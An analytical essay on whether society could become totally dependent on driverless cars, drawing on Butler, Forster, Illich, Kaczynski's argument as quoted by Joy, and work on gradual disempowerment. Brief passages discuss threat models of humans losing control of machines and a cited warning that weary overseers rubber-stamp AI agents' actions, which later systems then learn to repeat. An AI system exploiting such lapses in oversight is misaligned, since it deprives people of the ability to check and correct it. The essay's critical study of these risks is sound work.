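The outages of 2025 and 2026 ended within hours or days, and in the meantime people got by with paper, telephones and buses. A society totally dependent on a machine would have no such fallback. Total dependence would require three conditions at once: nobody could do some vital task without the machine, no working alternative existed, and the society couldn't cope with going back to doing without it. Vital tasks include getting food to shops and patients to hospital, but not getting people to concerts.

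Most people in cities already depend on food and electricity they couldn't provide themselves. But farmers and engineers can, many farms supply each city, and hospitals keep generators. This is ordinary dependence, in which individuals lack a skill that their society still has. In the same way, a family that has sold its car and lost its school bus depends on robotaxis, but its town doesn't as long as plenty of neighbours still drive.

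The power grid is a harder case. If electricity disappeared for good, most large cities would meet all three conditions, because people can't supply tall buildings with water by hand for long. This dependence is tolerable because people know how to repair the grid and can rebuild it. So anyone who thinks dependence on driverless cars would be worse has to show that people would lose the means to repair, replace or refuse the cars, as well as the habit of driving.

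### Butler's steam engines and Forster's Machine

Writers worried about total dependence on machines long before cars could drive themselves. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller visits a country that has destroyed its machinery. He translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the country to do so. Its unnamed author fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that exists in his day, and wants to stop that change while people still can.

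The second part of *The Machines* argues that machines will go from servants to masters by steps too small to notice, rather than through a battle, because people who use machines do better at each step than people who don't. It then describes a case in which every machine vanishes at once, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, and predicts that the human race would die out within six weeks. This thought experiment proves less than it seems to, because people who lose a machine usually still know how to make another.

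His example of steam power, in the concluding part of *The Machines*, is better. Steam had allowed the population to grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would leave people worse off than before they had it, as if their number had doubled with no more food to share. People can therefore depend on a machine even if they remember exactly how their grandparents managed without it, because there are now too many people to live that way.

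Butler also presented the opposing view through a second Erewhonian writer, who argues that machines are extra limbs and that a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On that view, someone who can't travel without a train is no worse off than someone who can't walk without legs. But machines, unlike legs, can fail for many people at the same time, and a company can switch them off.

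Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, imagined how such dependence might end. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects because such visits are rare. Each worker knows one part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, people complain and then get used to it, as they do with mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Then the beds stop appearing, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. There is talk of teaching people in Sumatra how the central power station in France works, but by then it is too late.

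Forster's short story is useful because it distinguishes losses that a study of skills might miss, though it isn't evidence that any of this would happen. His characters lose the equipment they need to leave the Machine, the knowledge to repair it, and any way to complain to someone who can act. But not all of humanity depends on the Machine. The main character, Vashti, has a rebellious son who has met people living outside it, on the surface.

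### Illich's radical monopoly

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described a kind of dependence that can arise without anyone forgetting a skill. Unlike an ordinary monopoly, in which one company controls a market, a "radical monopoly" exists when one type of product crowds out what people could do for themselves. Illich's main example was the car. It had spread Los Angeles out until walking and cycling were practically impossible, and in Thailand builders were filling in canals that families had travelled by rice boat.

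Illich thought that transport creates a need for more transport. A passage reposted as *Ivan Illich on Cars* describes a village high in the Andes that loses part of its local market once heavy trucks reach it. Later a paved road and a high school arrive, and young people leave for the city, until every family longs to see someone who lives hundreds of miles away.

By this definition, two competing robotaxi companies would break an ordinary monopoly but leave the radical one in place. They wouldn't have created the radical monopoly, because a suburb where nobody can walk to a shop already depends on cars, and it would still depend on them if they were driverless. Driverless cars would reduce that dependence for someone who can't drive, such as a child or a person with epilepsy, but might increase it for someone who can, if using a car came to require a company's permission and software as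 well as a road.

Illich also argued that reforms can strengthen a radical monopoly. When consumers campaign successfully for safer cars and better roads, people trust cars more and build more of their lives around them. This added dependence is a drawback of safer cars but not a reason to refuse them, and Illich did not weigh it carefully against the safety gains. He was also too sure of his forecasts. In the same book he wrote that the failure of the green revolution (the spread of high-yield crops) guaranteed worse starvation by 1985, but the share of people in poor countries who went hungry fell.

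### Kaczynski's argument, as Joy quotes it

The bluntest version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage of his that Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, first read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book doesn't name Kaczynski as the author until the next page. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and one of the bombs gravely injured a friend of Joy's, but he felt he had to confront the passage because he saw some merit in its reasoning. Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether that reasoning is valid.

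Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In one of the two futures he considers, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make. By then nobody can switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". This happens without people choosing to hand over power or machines seizing it. In the other future, a small elite keeps control of the machines. Kaczynski says an ordinary person might still control a few private ones, such as a car, but a robotaxi passenger doesn't control the car.

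The weak point in Kaczynski's argument is the move from letting machines decide to being unable to stop them. People can delegate many small decisions to machines and still be able to stop using them, if they have something else to use. Switching off robotaxis causes little disruption today. When Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the blackout, most people travelled by other means. The disruption would be far greater if robotaxis carried most commuters and driverless trucks carried most of the food. Kaczynski's conclusion therefore depends on what happens to the alternatives, which he hardly discusses.

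Joy put such worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis found this reassuring, but in Butler's treatise the danger is that the change is gradual. A slow change leaves time to build backups, but building them may never seem urgent.

Brown and Duguid, in a reply to Joy, recall that futurists of the 1950s expected a nuclear generator in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts made when a technology is new, including forecasts that driverless cars will replace every other kind. But these failed predictions don't show which step of Kaczynski's argument is wrong, and some technologies, including the car, did spread about as far as their promoters hoped.

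### When institutions no longer need human work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, focus more on why institutions serve people than on what people can do. Votes and purchases give people some control, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of people's protection comes from economies and governments being unable to run without human work. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so companies need people as both workers and customers. States need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, institutions could neglect people with less harm to themselves.

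Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. They also warn that one protection can weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would come to depend on the government when it no longer depended on their taxes.

Driving is a small example. Truck drivers can put pressure on a government because shops run out of stock when drivers stop work. Driverless trucks would remove that power, though they would also prevent a small group from cutting off everyone's food. One occupation losing its bargaining power is far less serious than humanity losing control, and Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss this case.

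They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a skill because they expect a machine to take it over. A teenager might skip driving lessons because robotaxis are supposed to arrive next year, or a town might put off replacing its buses. If enough people do this, they will need the robotaxis and will have trouble getting around if the robotaxis don't come.

There are reasons to doubt the larger argument. Norway was a healthy democracy before it found oil, and it remains one with a great deal of oil money. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, and rich democracies spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these institutions grew up while states needed workers and may not outlast that need. Nobody can test this yet, because no state has managed without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such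 scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still better at some essential work, institutions would continue to need them.

### How driving by hand could disappear

Illich described how Mexican undertakers gained control of burial. At first they struggled to find customers because families still knew how to bury their dead. In the 1960s funeral homes took over new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket and the service. By the time he wrote, legislators were making undertakers' services compulsory. Driving by hand could disappear in a similar order, first as people choose automated cars, then as roads are built around them, and finally as the law requires them.

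| Step | What has happened | What someone has proposed | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose automated driving | Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week | Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000 cars | Most trips become driverless |
| Cars lose their steering wheels | Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas in cars that have none | Tesla has said it will sell such a car, the Cybercab, to private buyers | Nobody can buy a new car with a steering wheel |
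| Insurance favours automation | In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade announced a discount of about half on miles driven with Tesla's FSD on | Lemonade expects to cut the price further as the software improves | Ordinary drivers can't afford cover |
| Fewer people hold licences | The share of American 16-year-olds with one fell by nearly half from 1983 to 2014, before robotaxis | No policy aims at this | Most adults never learn |
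| Roads suit automated cars | Michigan has tested equipment for them on a short stretch of Interstate 94 | The project's backers want a much longer corridor | Cities remove the signs and signals that people need |
| Law limits driving by hand | No American state has banned it from public roads in general | Elon Musk suggested in 2015 that the public might outlaw it, and said he hoped not | A ban covers most roads |

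The first row is the only one where automated driving has already changed how large numbers of people travel. Even there, half a million rides a week is a tiny share of the hundreds of millions of car trips people in the country make each day.

If automated miles are discounted, driving by hand could become more or less expensive than it is now, depending on who gives it up. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers, of whom 800 cost it $500 a year each in claims and 200 cost it $2,000. The average is $800. If 600 of the careful drivers switch to robotaxis, the average for the rest rises to $1,250. If 150 of the risky ones switch instead, it falls to $588. Driverless cars that brake early could also reduce crashes among human drivers, and a regulator could cap prices.

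Rules and prices can push a skill out of use even while the tools for it improve. Illich reports that in 1945 owners had built, or taken full responsibility for building, 32 per cent of single-family homes in Massachusetts, and that this fell to 11 per cent by 1970. Materials and tools had become better suited to building one's own house, but building codes, unions and mortgage rules had made it harder.

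A complete ban on driving by hand is probably the least likely step, because there are so many drivers and they vote. A ban on certain roads is easier to imagine, because most countries already restrict who may use some roads. Pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders may not use most motorways, although all three were using roads long before cars. San Francisco closed part of Market Street to private cars in 2020 and let Waymo pick up passengers there in 2025. It gave some human-driven Uber and Lyft cars the same permission, so the city was favouring hired cars over private ones, not automated driving over human driving. Still, residents may ride down that part of the street in a driverless car but may not drive their own cars there, which gives them some idea of what a partial ban would be like.

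A list like this can make the ending look more likely than it is. If people do come to prefer automated driving, and each of the other five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of all five happening is about a third. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. But a society could be in trouble without completing the list, since a ban would hardly matter if nobody could buy a car with a steering wheel.

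### Specialists and skills kept in reserve

The oldest reply to the worry about total dependence is that people have always given up skills in exchange for what specialists can do. About two in five American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty are now, yet Americans have far more food. People who never learned to farm have usually learned something more useful to others. Illich partly agreed. He wrote that people can understand a goldsmith's work without being able to do it, and he objected to specialisation only when it left people unable to understand or do much for themselves.

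This is a strong reply to anyone who regrets that a particular skill is becoming rare. It is weaker if the specialist is a machine. When most people stopped farming, others went on doing it and could teach it. If software did all the driving, engineers would understand the software, but there might be few people left who could drive a truck through snow. How many a society needs depends on how quickly they could teach everyone else. If $N_0$ people have the skill and each can train $s$ others in one round of lessons, and the trainees then teach too, the number after $k$ rounds is

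$$N_k = N_0(1+s)^k$$

The United States has about two million drivers of heavy trucks. Suppose it had to replace them all, and that each skilled driver could train ten people in six weeks. Starting with 200,000 skilled drivers, it would have enough after one round of training. Starting with 1,000, it would need four rounds, or nearly six months. Real training would be slower, since few people can teach a job they have just learned. A modest reserve of drivers would therefore help a lot, and the country wouldn't need everyone to keep up the skill.

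Institutions sometimes keep such a reserve. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it pointless. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or attack the satellites. The Navy could do this because it still had the books, the sextants and people who knew how to use them. It also had an obvious reason to fund the training, and could order its students to attend.

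People keep other old skills because they enjoy them. Americans still own several million horses, though they no longer rely on them to haul freight. Enthusiasts will probably keep driving by hand for the same reason, perhaps on private tracks. They would preserve the knowledge, but a few thousand people with sports cars couldn't deliver enough food for a city.

### Other ways to travel, and the value of safety

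People without a driverless car can sometimes walk, cycle or take public transport instead of driving themselves. A child who can walk to school doesn't need a car of either kind. In a dense city with trains, buses and cycle lanes, most people could get to work without cars, though the shops would still need deliveries. People in a suburb eight miles from the nearest supermarket couldn't manage so easily. Whether this reply works therefore depends on how a place is laid out, and Illich argued that cars change that layout.

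The Netherlands is a counterexample to Ivan Illich's view that people generally discover a radical monopoly too late. Cycling there fell steeply in the 1950s and 1960s as car ownership grew. After protests over road deaths and the 1973 oil crisis, Dutch governments built cycle paths and slowed traffic, and cycling recovered. The recovery took decades and a lot of public money. The Dutch also started with compact towns and people who still knew how to cycle, advantages that Houston could not count on.

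A safer system might also be worth depending on. If driverless cars prevented 80 per cent of American road deaths, they would save about 29,000 lives a year at 2018's rate, or almost 880,000 over thirty years. A single breakdown in those thirty years would have to kill that many people to cancel the benefit. The 80 per cent is an illustration, close to Waymo's figure for injury crashes rather than deaths. Even if the cars saved far fewer lives, the benefit would outweigh many weeks of disruption.

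This justifies using driverless cars heavily but not getting rid of everything else, since a country could save most of those lives and still keep its trains, footpaths and some people who can drive. If people drove 5 per cent of all miles by hand on public roads to stay in practice, at 2018's death rate, about 1,500 more people would die each year than if driverless cars covered those miles. A society might reasonably decide that this was too many and train its reserve drivers on closed roads and in simulators, as airlines train pilots.

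### How long it would take to go back

Nobody knows how fast drivers would lose their skill, but other things might take longer to restore. A state could change an insurance rule in months and train drivers in weeks, but replacing the cars would take much longer, and changing roads and suburbs longer still. Americans own roughly 290 million cars and trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 18 years at that rate. If most vehicles had no steering wheel, newly trained drivers would have very little to drive. The steering wheel is the nearest equivalent to Forster's respirators, and fitting some vehicles with controls that fold away would be a cheap precaution.

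The slow replacement of vehicles would also delay total dependence. Even if every new vehicle from tomorrow had no steering wheel, half of today's vehicles would still be on the road in about nine years, assuming that owners scrapped them at a steady rate. That would give people time to notice their growing dependence and change course. They may not use that time, since each buyer would be making a sensible choice about one car. Illich made the same observation about traffic when he wrote that far more people are against cars than are against driving them.

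Having several suppliers would make a way back to human driving less urgent, provided they don't share a weakness, such as reliance on a single mobile network. The benefit would also depend on whether a city could bring in another company's cars within days or would first need months of mapping and permits.

### Whether people could still say no

A society could meet all three conditions for total dependence and still be reasonably safe if it could make the people who run the machines fix them. If nobody could hold a supplier to account, even a society that fell well short of those conditions could be in a bad position.

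California's freeway ban, which followed the closed-lane incidents, shows that a regulator can still restrict driverless cars. The ban did little harm to anyone but Waymo and its customers. If driverless trucks carried most of the state's food on those freeways, officials would have the same power and the same evidence, but they would have to choose between endangering road crews and emptying the shops. Butler's treatise makes a similar point about a steam train driver, who can stop the engine whenever he pleases but will want to only at places other people have already fixed.

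Regulators also have to be able to judge what companies tell them. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who approve so many requests that they stop reading them. They also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects how developers train the next system. If tired people approve bad actions and developers train on those approvals, the system may learn to repeat them. Traffic officials don't approve each turn a car makes, but an agency that relied on a company's own data, and on AI to analyse it, could end up in a similar position. Police reports, school-bus cameras and crash investigators are valuable partly because they are independent of the company that runs the cars.

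A government could measure its dependence on automated driving by suspending one service in one area for a day, with plenty of warning, and recording which trips failed. The first trial would probably annoy commuters and reveal a few patients who had no other way to reach a clinic. If officials later had to cancel a trial because even one planned day was too risky, they would know that the alternatives had gone, and it would be better to learn this before a real failure.
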